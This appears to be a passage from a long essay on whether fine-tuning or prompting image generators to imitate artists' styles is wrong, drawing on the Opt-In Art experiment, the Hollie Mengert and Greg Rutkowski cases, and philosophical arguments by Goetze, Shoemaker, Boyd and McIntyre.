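A user who wants a particular artist's style can fine-tune a generator on some of that artist's works, as in case 4. People have done this with Stable Diffusion since 2022, but that model had already been trained on an enormous amount of art, so we can't tell from its success how much of the imitation came from the new pictures.

For *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) built an image generator whose training data contained almost no art. They started with a large collection of photographs, removed those whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "tapestry", and then used the image-text model CLIP to remove pictures that matched any of 30 art terms. This left 9.11 million photographs. They estimate that more than 191 million of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 32.9%, contain artwork.

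One of the researchers checked 10,000 of the photographs that passed the filter and found 71 with some artwork in them, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, compared with 315 in a sample taken before filtering. At that rate, the full set would still contain about 65,000 such pictures. The sample had no paintings, but it was too small to rule out as many as 2,700 in the full set. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that photographers make artistic choices about light and composition.

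Ren and colleagues also tried to keep knowledge of art out of the part of the model that reads prompts. Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP for this, which was trained on captioned pictures and so may encode what "cubism" looks like. They replaced it with a language model trained only on text. They also searched for any prompt that would make the finished model produce Van Gogh's style, and found none, although the same search succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

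Next, they chose 17 artists, including Monet, Picasso, Hokusai and Warhol, and picked between 9 and 50 paintings by each, about 22 on average. They trained a separate adapter for each artist. To keep the style apart from the subjects of the paintings, they captioned each painting with what it showed and added the phrase "in the style of sks art", where "sks" is a made-up word. Training then reduced the sum of two errors:

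total error = style error + 50 × content error

The style error is the usual squared error in estimating the noise, for a painting whose caption includes the phrase. The content error measures how far the adapted model's noise estimate differs from the original model's when the phrase is removed from the caption. Changing the model's behaviour when the phrase is absent increases the content error, so training links whatever is special about the paintings to the word "sks". When the researchers left out the content error, the style score in one test fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

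The photograph-only model learned the styles, with an average style score of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 when prompted with the artist's name. Ren and colleagues also showed people three works by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better. Of those who compared these two methods, 76.2% preferred the adapted photograph-only model, though it was slightly worse at depicting the prompt's content. In comparisons with real artworks, participants chose its pictures 17.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1% of the time, so most could still tell the difference.

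The comparison was uneven because one model had just trained on the artist's paintings, while the other was given only the artist's name. But it shows that a model can learn to imitate a painter without first training on millions of paintings. The researchers used an approximate method to trace which training pictures had most influenced some of the results. For a Picasso-style picture, the top five were all paintings from the small set, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top five were photographs.

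Most of the 17 artists are famous and dead. Ren and colleagues also tried the method on a living artist, Alan Kenny, training an adapter on 11 of his works with his permission. He thought the generated images were weakly composed, but he recognised his way of grading colour across landscapes and shapes, and expected people who knew his work to recognise it too. "I see me in them, yes, very strongly," he said. He called the experience terrifying and exciting.

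### Why one method needs hundreds and another about twenty

One team found a threshold of several hundred pictures, while another managed with 22. Much of the difference comes from how many times the model was trained on each picture. In the experiment with politicians, Verma and colleagues trained the model on 250 pictures of a person once each, scattered among thousands of unrelated ones. Ren and colleagues trained each adapter only on the paintings in its set, using five at a time for 1,000 steps, so each painting in a set of 22 was used about 230 times.

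The quality of the examples also differs. Ren and colleagues selected paintings by hand for consistent colour and brushwork, and captioned them for training. A generator trained on web images learns from whatever people have posted under an artist's name, including mislabelled pictures and photographs of the artist.

Training so many times on so few pictures increases the risk of memorisation. Ren and colleagues reduced this risk by attaching the adapter only to the model's later layers, which have less effect on a picture's overall layout.

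The two results therefore apply to different situations. A developer's general training has to include several hundred of an artist's pictures before users can imitate the artist by name, while a person adapting a model to one artist has to collect only two dozen. The artist doesn't have to be famous for someone to do this. In 2022, a Reddit user adapted Stable Diffusion to imitate the illustrator Hollie Mengert.

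### Taking a style from a single picture

Software could imitate a style from a single picture years before companies trained image generators on billions of them. In the mid-2010s, researchers developed "neural style transfer", which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. According to *StyleTextGen* (2026), the early methods matched statistics of the features that a neural network detects in pictures. The software adjusted the photograph until its textures and colours had roughly the same statistics as the painting's, while its objects stayed in place. But researchers had usually first trained the network to recognise objects in more than a million photographs, so the software didn't rely on the painting alone.

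*Break Stylistic Sophon* (2025) describes two main ways to imitate a style with today's generators. One is to fine-tune the model on a picture and link the picture's style to a new word, much as Ren and colleagues did with their sets of paintings. StyleDrop, which Google researchers introduced in 2023 for a generator called Muse, can do this with one picture by training a small number of extra weights.

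The other route is to supply a reference picture along with the prompt, which requires no training on the artist's work. StyleAligned, published in 2024, has the model use its internal description of the reference picture at each step as it removes noise from the new one. This carries over colours and brushwork without changing the model's weights. IP-Adapter uses an add-on, already trained on many other pictures, that converts any reference picture into a signal that guides the generator alongside the text.

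Researchers are still working on this approach. *Sissi* (2026) and *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) both take a style from a reference picture without training on it, and *StyleComposer* (2026) combines several references. Ordinary users can also supply reference pictures, either through Midjourney's style-reference feature or by uploading them to the image tools in ChatGPT and Gemini.

A model can't reliably separate an artist's style from the subject of a single picture. In the harbour at night, the blue might be the artist's habitual colour or just the colour of the night. A second painting would help to settle that. *Break Stylistic Sophon* criticises existing methods for copying a reference picture's textures instead of learning how the artist works. Such methods may convincingly reproduce the look of one picture without capturing the artist's style as a whole.

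### The other pictures behind case 3

In case 3, someone adapts a finished generator to a single picture, so the table of cases lists one picture and one artist. Those counts leave out the images the generator was already trained on, and Ren and colleagues' results show how much the imitation depends on them. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, StyleAligned had an average style score of 0.47, the best in that comparison, and people preferred its pictures to those of the photograph-only model with an adapter about two times in three. With the photograph-only model, StyleAligned's score fell to 0.22. In a smaller test of the same change with five artists, its score fell from 0.43 to 0.12, and that of StyleID, a similar single-picture method, fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

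The second model made much worse use of the reference picture, though the picture was just as informative. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the art in Stable Diffusion's training data. Unlike a model trained only on photographs, a model trained on millions of paintings has learned how brushwork, palette and outline vary from one artist to another, so one example may be enough to identify the combination the user wants.

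Some of the drop may have occurred because the photograph-only model also trained on far fewer pictures overall, 9 million compared with about 600 million. Either way, the ability to pick up a style from one picture came from training on a very large number of others. Ren and colleagues found that adapters trained on about two dozen paintings could make up for the missing art, but they didn't test whether an adapter trained on a single painting could.

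Training the starting model only on pictures whose owners had agreed would therefore address the objections of the people whose work gave the generator its general skill, but not those of the artist who made the reference picture. That artist's permission, which Kenny gave, resolves the objection to the imitation but not to training on the other pictures.

### What an artist gains by being left out

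If a developer thoroughly removes an illustrator's work from the next training set, typing the illustrator's name should no longer produce a recognisable imitation. This gives the illustrator some protection, because anyone can easily type a name. But thorough removal is difficult, because the developer has to find copies on other people's pages as well as on the illustrator's own site, including those captioned with a nickname or only a surname. If a few hundred copies remain, typing the name may still produce an imitation.

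Removing the illustrator's works from the training data doesn't stop a user who has copies from imitating the style. Anyone who can save a dozen of the works from a website can train an adapter, and anyone who can save one can attach it as a reference. Ren and colleagues set out to show that generators could respect artists' consent, but they conclude from their own experiment that restricting the training data may not protect a style if a few examples are enough to imitate it. Even if a developer trained only on pictures whose owners had agreed, a user could still imitate an artist who had refused.

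Responsibility for the imitation depends on who supplied the artist's pictures. If a generator responds to an artist's name because its developer scraped thousands of their pictures, the developer supplied the means, perhaps without having heard of the artist. If a user uploads the pictures, the user has singled out the artist, and the developer's role was to build a tool that accepts them. An artist who objects to having their pictures copied for training has good reason to demand their removal, but one who objects to being imitated needs an argument that applies to whoever does the imitating and explains why the student with the harbour picture did nothing wrong.

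## Whether it is wrong to imitate one artist's style

Imitating an artist's style is probably not wrong in itself. If it were, the student with the harbour picture would have done wrong, and so would most working illustrators at some point in their training. But people who imitate a living artist often also do something else, such as letting others believe the artist made the picture. Some of these acts are wrong whether the imitator uses a pencil or a computer model. Two cases from 2022 show how hard it can be to separate imitation from these other acts.

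### Hollie Mengert and Greg Rutkowski

In autumn 2022, Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, received an email about a Reddit post. Somebody had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and published the model for anyone to use. Baio (2022) interviewed both Mengert and the person responsible in *Invasive Diffusion*.

Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in Canada, wanted to make a series of comic books, which would have taken him years by hand, but he couldn't get a consistent comic-book look out of Stable Diffusion. He had never heard of Mengert, but another Reddit user was trying to adapt the model to her work and getting poor results, so Kalu improved the set of pictures and trained a version himself. Training took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. He used DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method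 that Google had announced that August. Google had held back its code for fear of misuse, but an Amazon engineer published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days after the announcement.

Mengert told Baio that she would have refused if Kalu had asked. She also couldn't have given permission for all the pictures, because she had drawn some of them for Disney and Penguin Random House, which own them. So Kalu had both Mengert and the companies to ask. Disney could object to the copying of its pictures, while Mengert could object that the model imitated her way of drawing and carried her name.

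The use of her name bothered Mengert most. Users had to type "holliemengert artstyle" to get the look, even though she didn't recognise herself in the results. The model had picked up her brush textures and some of her colours, which she considers the most superficial part of her work, but the characters didn't reflect decisions she would have made.

On Reddit, Kalu had said it was arbitrary to draw a line between using Stable Diffusion at all and adapting it to one person. He was less sure when Baio asked whether the artist should have a say, and conceded that this case "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". After hearing how Mengert felt, he took two minutes to rename the model Illustration-Diffusion and add a note that she was not affiliated with it. He said he had used her name so as not to hide whose work he had trained on. Two days later he released another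 model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic-book artist James Daly III.

Kalu had named the model after Mengert to credit her, but she felt the name tied her to a tool she had nothing to do with. He could have credited her in the model's description instead, and renaming the model largely resolved that part of her complaint. But he had still used 32 pictures without asking anyone, and strangers could still produce something close to her style.

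Users could imitate Greg Rutkowski, a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes for games such as Magic: The Gathering, by typing his name into a prompt, without adapting a model. MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022) reported about 93,000 prompts containing his name on Lexica, a website that tracked pictures made with Stable Diffusion, compared with around 2,000 or fewer for Picasso. Rutkowski had put many good-quality pictures online with English alt-text, which made them easy to scrape. At first he thought the attention might bring him a new audience, but then he searched for his name and found pictures he hadn't made.

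Rutkowski's name stopped working in prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released that November. Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* describes this as the company's response to his public objection, but the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied having removed artists' work or blocked their names. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Mostaque attributed the change to a new text encoder, the part of the model that reads prompts. The old encoder came from OpenAI and recognized many more artists. Fortune (2022) reported much the same. If Mostaque was right, Rutkowski's objection didn't cause the change. Either way, the change didn't last, because a user called Lykon trained an adapter to bring the style back, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*.

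### What sort of theft it could be

Artists often call this kind of training theft, and Goetze distinguishes what they might mean. The literal meaning is a heist, in which someone removes an artwork from where it belongs. Training a generator doesn't do this, and Mengert still had all 32 of her pictures afterwards. An open letter from artists, journalists and academics called the training of generators "the greatest art heist in history", but Goetze reads "heist" as emphasis and thinks critics who attack it literally are arguing in bad faith.

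Plagiarism is a better candidate. Goetze defines it as illicitly claiming to have created something that someone else created, entirely or in large part. The victim still has the work but loses credit for it. One way to plagiarise is to copy a particular picture and claim it as your own. A generator can help someone do that, even by accident, because it occasionally reproduces a training picture. Goetze thinks this happens too rarely to be the main charge.

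A student who submits a generated picture for a digital painting assignment is handing in work that somebody else did. The same picture would be fine if the assignment were to write a good prompt and touch up the result. Goetze counts the submission as deception because the student hides how they made the picture. The student deceives the teacher, not any of the artists whose pictures the developer used.

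Goetze accepts that taking credit for someone's distinctive style can harm the artist, because clients may go to a cheap imitator instead. But a defender of image generators can reply that beginners have always imitated artists they admire while developing their own style. The defender could add that the imitations show, at most, immature practice and bad behaviour that is common online, and don't make every use of a generator theft. Goetze ultimately bases the charge of theft on developers' use of artists' labour without consent.

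Goetze was looking for a single charge that would apply to image generators as such, which excludes wrongs that only occur rarely. A rare wrong can still be serious for the person it happens to. If someone sells a close copy of one of Mengert's princesses as an original design, the harm to her is no smaller because most users never do this.

### David Davidson loses control of his style

Human artists imitate one another's styles all the time, as the philosopher Shoemaker points out (cited in Bozenhard, 2026, *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*). Shoemaker tests artists' grievances on an imaginary digital artist, David Davidson, who makes a modest living from commissions and shares his pictures on social media. His fans start posting pictures made with Midjourney in his style. One shows a Valkyrie riding a griffon, much like a picture he has already published.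 Another shows Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson, a scene that the fan who posted it has commissioned from David. He has spent hours painting it, while Midjourney made its version in seconds. David then learns that Midjourney's developer trained it on his work.

Shoemaker considers three complaints David could make. The first is that he may lose customers, which Shoemaker considers a serious problem but the same one weavers faced when power looms arrived. The second is that the developer is free-riding on the years he spent building a style and an audience, though Shoemaker thinks a right against that would amount to a patent. The third is that David no longer controls what people make in his style, so someone could use it on posters for a political cause he detests.

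The complaint about control matters most here, because David could still make it if he lost no money and the developer paid him. Kant made a similar complaint about pirate publishers in 1785. He argued that a book is its author speaking to the public, and that a publisher carries out this business in the author's name. A pirate publisher therefore makes the author speak without permission, which is wrong even if the author loses no sales. If David is the author of his style as well as of his pictures, anyone who makes a new picture in that style might also be speaking for him without permission.

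Shoemaker replies by distinguishing mimicry from impersonation. A mimic makes a picture that looks like one of David's, while an impersonator leads people to believe that David made it. The political posters wrong him if voters conclude that he supports the cause, but that happens only if someone presents them misleadingly. A fan who posts the griffon and says that it came from Midjourney has mimicked David without impersonating him.

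Shoemaker then argues that training can't take over David's speech, because the developer's software processes his pictures without showing them to an audience. A user who publishes a generated picture does show it to an audience, but the picture isn't David's work unless it closely matches one of his, and the same is true of a painting by a human follower.

David could still insist that the style itself belongs to him. Shoemaker doesn't rule this out, but points out that the claim would count equally against every human artist who had learned from David. David used to control the style only because nobody else could paint that way. Similarly, a shopkeeper controls local prices when there are no competitors, and a new shop across the road doesn't violate the shopkeeper's rights.

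This reply shows only that a complaint about control of a style can't apply to image generators alone. Someone could accept that and say that close human imitators do wrong too. That position is hard to accept, though, because almost every artist would then need permission from others, and the student with the harbour picture would need it before drawing a railway station.

Kant's own view gives David little support. Kant didn't regard works of art as speech and thought people could reproduce them freely, according to AcaWiki's *Freedom, ownership and copyright*, a summary of a paper on his view of intellectual property. To defend a Kantian right over style, one would have to extend his argument from books to pictures, and then from pictures to style.

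Shoemaker's reply is weaker on misattribution, which mimicry can cause without anyone intending it. Rutkowski's imitators typed his name to get a certain look, and the name stayed attached when the pictures spread. Hyperallergic's *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* reports that pictures falsely credited to him drowned out his real work in searches. Rutkowski told MIT Technology Review that he didn't blame the people who used his name, because to them it was "a cool experiment". Shoemaker expects this kind of confusion to fade as imitations become common, presumably because people will stop assuming that a David Davidson picture is by David Davidson. That would protect David from false attribution, but people would also stop recognising his real pictures as his.

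### Style as part of a person

The best case that imitating an artist's style is wrong comes from Yi (2026), who argues in *When Style Becomes Substance* that a recognisable style could be part of someone's identity, as a voice can be. Yi draws on the right of publicity, which in some U.S. states protects people against unauthorised use of their identity. In *Midler v. Ford*, a car advertisement used an imitation of Bette Midler's voice, without her name or picture. The court sided with Midler, writing that "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity." In *White v. Samsung*, the same court sided with the game-show presenter Vanna White over an advertisement that showed a robot dressed to resemble her, ready to turn letters on a board.

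Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, so this goes further than Shoemaker's rule against impersonation. It also applies to human imitators, as it must to support David's complaint. But both advertisers used a particular celebrity's recognisability to sell something. An agency that orders a campaign in Mengert's style to borrow her appeal does something similar, whether it uses a model or hires an illustrator. The student isn't borrowing the harbour artist's appeal, and may be drawing for people who have never seen the harbour.

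Styles also differ from voices because artists pass them on and arrive at them independently. If artists had a right to their styles, two painters who had both settled on flat blue planes would each have a claim against the other. A right that depends on public recognition also gives the least to people who aren't well known. In *Copyrighting Style*, Buccafusco (2025) likewise objects that court rulings that treat style as protected by copyright tend to give famous artists broader rights than unknown ones.

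Yi also compares style to architecture. U.S. law doesn't let anyone own arches or columns, but it protects an original arrangement of them in a building. By analogy, Van Gogh could not have owned swirling brushstrokes, but he might have owned his way of combining them with other features. But the law protects the design of a particular building, which corresponds to a particular painting rather than a style, and copyright already covers particular paintings.

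### Where artists put the line

Artists distinguish influence from a rip-off, though they don't all draw the line in the same place. Goetze quotes the writer Austin Kleon, who tells beginners to copy their heroes but adds, "Don't just steal the style, steal the thinking behind the style." By that rule, a student who works out why the orange outline makes the harbour feel cold, and applies that reasoning to a different problem, has been influenced, while one who puts an orange outline round everything is closer to ripping the artist off.

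For *Copying style, Extracting value*, Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30 pictures by each of four professional illustrators in New York, with their consent. The illustrators made a similar distinction when they tried the models. They recognised textures, colours and shading, but didn't think that these added up to their styles. One said she would draw rocks with one texture and grass with another, but the model had mixed the two. They also saw an artist's choice of what to draw as part of style. Another illustrator never draws animals, so a zoo in her style made little sense to her.

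The artists tended to find imitations of one another's work more convincing than imitations of their own. This fits with a larger survey in *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software that slightly alters pictures to mislead models that imitate styles. Participants saw work by 23 artists alongside generated imitations, and 77% rated the imitations successful or very successful. Some noticed differences but doubted that the public would. An artist can therefore lose clients who don't see the difference, even when the artist is right that a model has missed the point of their work.

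Porquet and colleagues studied only four people and used an early model. Two of the three people who declined to take part did so because they would find it too confronting to see a machine easily reproduce their life's work. The moral argument can't depend on objections like Mengert's, that the result isn't really her style, because these may weaken as models get better, while a better imitation would, if anything, give her more reason to complain.

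The illustrators also had complaints that predate image generators. To save money, design studios have long had their own employees draw in a freelancer's style. One illustrator said that clients had "always" grabbed illustration this way, and done it badly. The illustrators resent this even though the imitators are human and scrape nothing. They seem to object that the client wants a particular person's look but avoids hiring that person.

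Buccafusco has a similar idea of style but reaches a more permissive verdict. He imagines a young painter, Leo, who spends many hours learning how an established painter, Frida, renders shadows and sunsets. Leo then paints his hometown in Oregon her way and sells the picture honestly as his own. In a second version, Leo asks a generator for the same scene in Frida's style. Buccafusco agrees with the illustrators that style is partly a matter of subject, and proposes that copyright should protect the combination of subject and treatment. Leo would not infringe in either version, because Frida never painted that town. The illustrators think copying the surface without the subject fails to capture style, while Buccafusco treats the different subject as a reason to allow the imitation.

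Other artists care less about resemblance than about permission. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, recruited largely through artists' professional networks. The researchers were surprised by how much participants objected to developers taking their work without permission or payment, in addition to objecting to the existence of AI art. One participant would have had "no problem" with the tools if developers had asked and paid artists and users had paid too. But payment wouldn't satisfy everyone. According to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), many artists don't want generators to use their signature style, which may have taken them years to develop.

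Part of the disagreement comes from the word "rip-off", which can mean unoriginal or unfair. Bozenhard separates these meanings in discussing "inspirational responsibility", creators' responsibility for how they use other people's work. James Joyce earns aesthetic praise for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, while a dull piece of fan fiction may deserve aesthetic criticism for adding nothing. The moral question is whether the imitator gave due credit and respected the other creator's interests, which doesn't depend on how good the imitation is.

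### What can be wrong with a single imitation

To see what is wrong in Mengert's case apart from the technology, suppose a skilled illustrator spends a month studying the same 32 pictures and learns to draw like Mengert. Most people would let the illustrator keep working that way, but would object to certain other things the illustrator might do, most of which require only one picture.

Signing a drawing with Mengert's name is the clearest case of wrongful imitation, because it deceives the buyer and makes Mengert answer for something she didn't draw. Tracing one of her princesses and selling it as an original is also wrong, because it takes a specific picture and the credit for it. Both acts are wrong even if the illustrator does them only once.

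Harassment can also be done with a single picture and no generator. Far-right trolls edited the cartoonist Sarah Andersen's comics to carry racist messages, and she had to explain to angry readers that the words weren't hers. Andersen (2022) describes one comic in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* in which they left her drawings alone and changed only the text, using a typeface she found a convincing imitation of her handwriting. The trolls borrowed very little of her style, but they used it to attribute words to her that she hadn't written, which is close to what Kant objected to.

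Choosing a living artist to imitate is less clearly wrong. Unlike Van Gogh, living artists can lose work, feel humiliated or object, so an imitator has more to consider. But students imitate living artists too, usually out of admiration. It looks worse when the aim is to replace the artist, as when studios copy a freelancer's style to avoid paying the freelancer. Even then, businesses often try to take a particular competitor's customers, and we don't usually say this wrongs anyone if they do it honestly. Targeting someone probably isn't wrong by itself but makes other wrongs worse.

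It is even harder to judge whether an imitator should stop when the artist asks. If the harbour artist asked the student to give up flat blue planes, the student could reasonably say no, because asking doesn't give an artist a right over a way of drawing, and the student can't unlearn it anyway. But someone who publishes a model of one artist's style can take it down in a minute, and refusing is at least inconsiderate when the artist minds a great deal and complying takes so little effort. Harrison Dupré reports that Lykon offered to remove the Rutkowski adapter if Rutkowski got in touch, although Rutkowski had already objected publicly. An offer like that leaves the artist to find and contact everyone who makes such a model.

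The student did none of these things, so the imitation in case 1 isn't wrong, as most people expect. The imitation is no worse when someone adapts a generator to the harbour picture and openly draws railway stations with it (case 3), though copying the picture for training or the way the developer built the generator may be objectionable. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few dozen works (case 4) can take more of what is distinctive about the artist, because thirty pictures show more of a style than one does. That makes the artist easier to replace or impersonate, but it isn't a new kind of wrong.

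Rutkowski's trouble with search engines is different because it depends on volume. If one stranger's picture of a dragon had turned up under his name, he could have asked the website to correct the credit. He could hardly do that for thousands of pictures, posted by people who mostly meant no harm and may not have claimed that he painted them. Volume also affects David's control over what his style stands for. One poster for a cause he hates would barely change how the public sees his work, but ten thousand might, even if all of them were honestly labeled.

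## Whether a model may learn what a person may

If the student may learn from the harbour picture, it seems that a developer may train a model on it for the same reason. Boyd sets out this human-learning comparison as an argument about AI models in general. In outline:

1. A person may read, watch and listen to a great deal online and draw on it to make new works.
2. A person may also make money from those works.
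3. It makes no moral or legal difference how much someone takes in, or how fast.
4. An AI model can also take in a great deal and draw on it to make new works.
5. The only relevant difference between the model and the person is how much the model takes in, and how fast.
6. So AI companies do nothing wrong when they build programs that use copyrighted works this way.

Critics mostly dispute steps 3 and 5. Those who reject step 3 think quantity or speed can make a harmless act wrong, while those who reject step 5 think a model differs from a person in some other way that matters. We can test step 5 separately by asking whether a model may learn from a single picture, since quantity is then not an issue.

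AI companies and their backers use this argument, though Boyd doesn't endorse it. Boyd quotes the makers of the music generator Udio, who compared their model to students who listen to music and study scores. Perault (2026) wrote in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that anyone who can lawfully access information may read it, analyse it and build on it. Perault was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

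The argument also switches from the model to the company between steps 5 and 6. In case 1, the same student looks at the harbour, learns from it and draws the railway station. With a generator, the developer collects the pictures and runs the training, the model's weights change, and a user asks for the new picture. Several of the replies below depend on whether we compare the student with the developer, the model or the user.

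### The stolen wheat

Goetze's argument about labour in *AI Art is Theft* starts from a comparison that a digital artist posted on Twitter. Bakers who want to sell bread have to buy wheat. In the comparison, somebody builds robots that fly to the farmers' fields, harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to the bakers. The bread is as good as ever, but the farmers get nothing.

Goetze supports this with an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves and therefore their labour. When they work on something that nobody owns, they mix their labour with it and come to own the result. An artist's unowned materials include ideas, stories, artistic techniques and works in the public domain. The illustrator who made the picture of the harbour at night from such materials owns it. A developer who trains a model on the picture without permission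 is like someone who bakes a cake with stolen grain and has no right to the cake, despite the work of baking it.

One objection is that Locke thought labour deserved a reward because it was unpleasant, whereas artists enjoy theirs. Goetze replies that long stretches of artistic work are unpleasant too, and that people who enjoy physical work still own what they make.

The objection that artists also use one another's pictures is harder to answer. The student benefited from the harbour artist's labour without asking or paying. If that is theft, the student is a thief, and so is almost every other artist. If the student is innocent because the harbour artist still has the picture, the developer seems innocent too. Goetze puts this as a dilemma: either all art, or at least much of it, is theft, or none is, including art made with AI.

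It is hard to escape the dilemma by saying that the student takes only an idea, which nobody owns, while the developer copies the whole picture. A student who saves the picture of the harbour to a laptop to study it has also copied all of it, and hardly anyone would call that theft. The student may also remember more of the picture than a model keeps of one picture among hundreds of millions.

Without some addition, the labour argument applies equally to a developer who trains a generator on artists' work and a student who learns from it. Goetze adds an appeal to what artists expect when they share their work, and to the speed and scale of generators. Some writers instead compare minds with machines, arguing that generative AI can't be creative because it has no body, or that it differs from human creativity because it is deterministic. Goetze sets these arguments aside as metaphysical, and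 doubts the second because it would make human creativity depend on a particular kind of free will.

### A right as broad as a patent

Shoemaker, who invented the case of David Davidson, thinks the labour argument would give copyright holders too much control. Copyright mainly stops people from copying a work or showing it in public, while a patent stops them from making, using or selling an invention, even as part of something new. Because patents restrict others so much more, they are harder to get. In the United States, an artist gets copyright just by making an original picture, but an inventor has to apply and show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Of the U.S. patent applications filed between 1996 and 2005, 55.8% succeeded.

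If artists could forbid every profitable use of their pictures, they would have something close to a patent on each one without meeting the conditions for a patent. The student would need a licence from the harbour artist before selling the picture of the railway station, just as an inventor needs one to build on a patented machine. Shoemaker expects struggling artists would pay more in licence fees to the big owners of pictures and films than they would ever collect.

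The obvious repair is a right that covers only AI training. Shoemaker calls this ad hoc, because nothing in the complaint about free-riding explains why an artist may stop a developer, but not another artist, from learning from their work. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* nevertheless proposes such a right because AI systems can process vast amounts of material. The right therefore need not be arbitrary, but a justification based on quantity gives little support to an artist whose single picture somebody has used to adapt a generator.

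To argue that a generator doesn't copy, Shoemaker describes a visitor to the Louvre's sculpture rooms who fills a notebook with general observations about the range of heights, materials, motifs, curves and shadows, and how these go together. The visitor plans to sell the notebook to a friend who wants to be a sculptor. The notebook isn't a copy of any sculpture, and Shoemaker thinks a generator's components relate to the pictures used to make them in the same way.

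The example fits most training pictures, but not the ones that researchers have recovered almost whole from Stable Diffusion and other models. To cover those, a few pages of the notebook would have to be exact enough for a workshop to cast replicas from them. The example also leaves out the copies that a developer makes in order to train the model. To include them, we can have the visitor photograph every sculpture, write the notebook at home and delete the photographs. The visitor may have broken a rule against photography, but the notebook is the same as if they had only looked.

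Even with the notebook, the friend needs years of practice to learn to carve, whereas a generator gives its users both the observations and the skill. The Louvre's sculptors are also long dead. If the visitor took notes at a living sculptor's exhibition and sold them to rivals who wanted to undercut that sculptor, we might think worse of it, even though everyone involved would be human.

We would ask whether the visitor had a right to write and sell the notebook, not whether the notebook had a right to learn from the sculptures. The same applies to an image generator and its developer, so the developer's closest human counterpart may be someone who studies pictures to make a tool, rather than the student.

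### The word "learning"

Boyd objects to the way defenders of the comparison describe software as listening, studying, learning and creating. These are things that people do, or at least intelligent beings with moral status, and nobody would object to a person doing them. Boyd thinks that using the words uncritically for a program hides a jump in the reasoning. When Udio's makers wrote about their model, they put "listened" in quotation marks but not "learned".

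We let people learn from copyrighted images because they benefit from it, they can hardly avoid it, and without it there would be no new artists. A model doesn't benefit from training, so calling both processes "learning" isn't enough to show that a model may do what a student may.

That still doesn't show that training is wrong. Described without the borrowed words, training is the developer's software adjusting a model's weights. Someone who thinks this wrongs the artist has to explain why, and the explanation may also apply to models that don't generate images. Software also extracts patterns from copyrighted pictures when researchers train a classifier to recognise painters, or when a company trains a program to describe pictures to blind people. If it is wrong for a machine to extract those patterns, these uses are wrong too. Goetze accepts something like this, and suggests that some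 models that generate nothing may involve theft. Most people who object to image generators would probably want a narrower principle.

### Freedom of thought and house rules

The philosopher James McIntyre looks for a right that would restrict developers without restricting artists. In a 2026 reply, Bozenhard reports that McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, whether a person or a machine does it. McIntyre therefore doesn't rely on a difference in how people and machines learn. He finds it "not remotely clear" what such a difference would be or why it should matter morally, and he offers two other arguments instead.

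One is about freedom of thought. Suppose artists did have something like a patent on their pictures. When a person learns from a picture, that person's freedom of thought would typically outweigh the artist's right. A model has no moral status, and so no freedom of thought to outweigh that right. This directly answers Shoemaker, since it explains how a very broad right could still allow the student to learn from pictures. But McIntyre ends up doubting, because of the nature of authorship, that artists have such a broad right.

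Freedom of thought might not protect the student enough. It clearly covers looking at the picture of the harbour and working out how the artist got the effect, but it less clearly covers using that effect in a picture of a railway station and selling it, which a patent on the effect would stop. For that, the student would need some further right, such as freedom of expression.

Developers also have freedom of thought, and people often think with the help of machines. An art historian might use software to measure how a thousand painters used blue, and it would be odd to say the historian lost that freedom by using software. Perault makes a similar argument, extending people's liberty to learn to cover AI. But a developer who trains a generator usually isn't trying to learn anything about the pictures. Somebody can adapt a model to the harbour without anyone understanding the harbour better.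 The developer is making a product, and freedom of thought is a weak defence for that. It protects the historian and the student mostly because they are trying to learn something, and a person who made the same product by hand could not claim much more protection than the developer.

Part of the argument holds despite these problems. Forbidding people to learn from what they see would mean policing their memories, whereas a developer forbidden to use a picture only has to leave out a file. An artist's wish not to be learned from could therefore bind a developer even if it is too weak to bind a student.

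McIntyre prefers his other argument, which compares websites with art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid them to take photographs. Likewise, a website's owner may let people browse but forbid programs that collect pictures for AI training. On this view, someone can be free to look at a picture but not to scrape it, without anyone having to claim ownership of a style or an idea.

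Bozenhard objects that the right belongs to whoever runs the website, who often isn't the artist. McIntyre answers that artists can sometimes negotiate with website owners for protection. Bozenhard thinks only a few very famous artists have that much influence, and that most depend on galleries and large platforms to be seen. A platform can also change its rules or train its own models. Meta trains AI on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who leaves Instagram to avoid this may lose most of their audience.

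The criticism is convincing, and reposting makes the problem worse because any site that carries a copy may allow scraping. The gallery argument is also little help in judging someone who saves twenty pictures by hand in an ordinary browser and then trains an adapter on them.

The argument also does not depend on any difference between people and machines. A gallery can forbid sketching as well as photography, and a student with a pencil must then obey. On this view, scraping is wrong only when it breaks the owner's rules, so the artist has no complaint if there was no rule against it.

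### Who can answer for the use

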